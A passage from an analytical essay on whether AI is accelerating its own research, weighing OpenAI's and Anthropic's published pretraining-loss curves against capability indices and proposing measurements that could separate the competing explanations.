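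When Naam matches each company's data to the model it was using, the gaps shrink but remain large, at 33-fold and 41-fold. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a checkable result, which real research often lacks. Requiring high reliability widens the gap, because an agent that fails at a third of long tasks can still save its user a lot of work.

Naam's stronger evidence is about growth, since a gap in the level of ability doesn't show that progress is slow. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This suggests that benchmark scores, including AECI, overstate how quickly AI is taking over research. The comparison covers only four months, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. This evidence therefore can't rule out that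 Anthropic's models were helping its researchers more than OpenAI's models were helping theirs.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A measure with no tasks at all avoids some of these problems. A language model in pretraining assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average surprise at the token that really comes next:

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

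In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data. A lower loss means that a model predicts the code better. The published losses go back to GPT-3.5.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly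 fourfold to tenfold.

Such a break is striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. But loss falls both when a company trains a bigger model and when it finds a better method, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster research. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, so it can't be used to separate the effects of bigger models and better methods.

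The timing may also have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used chips that were already available for a larger run. gw considers this the default explanation, to be rejected only if another explains the timing better.

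A steady underlying pace with a two-year delay can produce nearly all of the apparent sevenfold acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Averaged over the four years, that is roughly 0.047 a year. At that pace, if no new work had reached OpenAI's models for two of those years, we would expect the loss to fall by about 0.06 before February 2026 and by about 0.13 afterwards, as the delayed work arrived.

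Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 5% higher. This could hide real progress and make the flat part of the curve too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later.

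Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response to Pachocki's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than in OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was nearly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's was still falling.

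The comparison supports gw's account of why OpenAI's break was so sharp. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's models also improved faster. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not the levels or slopes.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

If OpenAI's base models suddenly started improving seven times as fast, its finished models should also have sped up somewhat. But neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues use in their reviews of new models, shows a break in the trend at that point.

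Three of those researchers offered an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and companies can train it to use those tokens better. Such training can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI relied mainly on such training before 2026 and then shifted towards better base models, scores could keep rising at a steady rate while the loss stayed flat and then fell. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

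For example, GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 4.5 points for each doubling of A, that 22-point difference corresponds to nearly five doublings, none of which showed up in the loss. Kaplan has found that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also raised capabilities a lot while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

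Loss therefore measures one component of AI progress. A rapid fall in loss could be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and a flat curve could coincide with rapid gains elsewhere. The sevenfold figure is therefore not a measure of the growth of A in Jones's equation. The capability indices cover more of what the feedback loop requires, but they rely on benchmarks where the best models already score near the maximum. Neither loss nor the indices show a self-sustaining acceleration at OpenAI in 2026.

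### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Companies could settle a good part of this question with data they already have or could collect within months. The most valuable measurement would be software progress with training compute held fixed. A company could take its training methods from the start of each year, use each set to train a model of the same modest size, apply the post-training methods from the same date, and report both the loss and the capability scores. This would exclude gains from larger training runs. Testing at one modest size would miss methods that work only at large scale, so the company should repeat the test at two or three sizes.

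The same company would also need to publish its inputs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular disclosures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The first and third would directly inform estimates of r. Calculating growth requires figures from more than one date, and the compute figures would have to separate experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers. Tadepalli's dispute with METR is largely about how fast the experiments portion grew after October 2025, which a quarterly table could show.

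| Measurement | If the feedback loop drives the speed-up | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability slope over the next year | Keeps getting steeper | Stays at the new slope (late reasoning training) or falls back (a one-off jump) |
| Pretraining loss in OpenAI's next models | Keeps falling fast without larger training runs | Falls more slowly once the delayed work is used up |
| Experiment compute since October 2025 | Grew at about its old rate | Grew much faster than before |
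| Research output of teams given a new model early | Rises by more with each new model | Rises little, or by less each time |

The last row requires a trial with randomly chosen teams, but the others need only records. Each has a weakness on its own. A steeper slope could come from extra chips, and a slower fall in loss could mean that a company had moved its effort to reinforcement learning. If a company published all four series, it would be much harder to attribute the results to these other causes.

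Loss would be even more useful if companies measured it on the same text. They would have to agree on a sample that no model has seen, keep it secret, and report the loss per character, so that differences in how models split text into tokens wouldn't matter. Pachocki wants common limits on AI development that refer to such a measure, and Kaplan has offered to work on shared ones.
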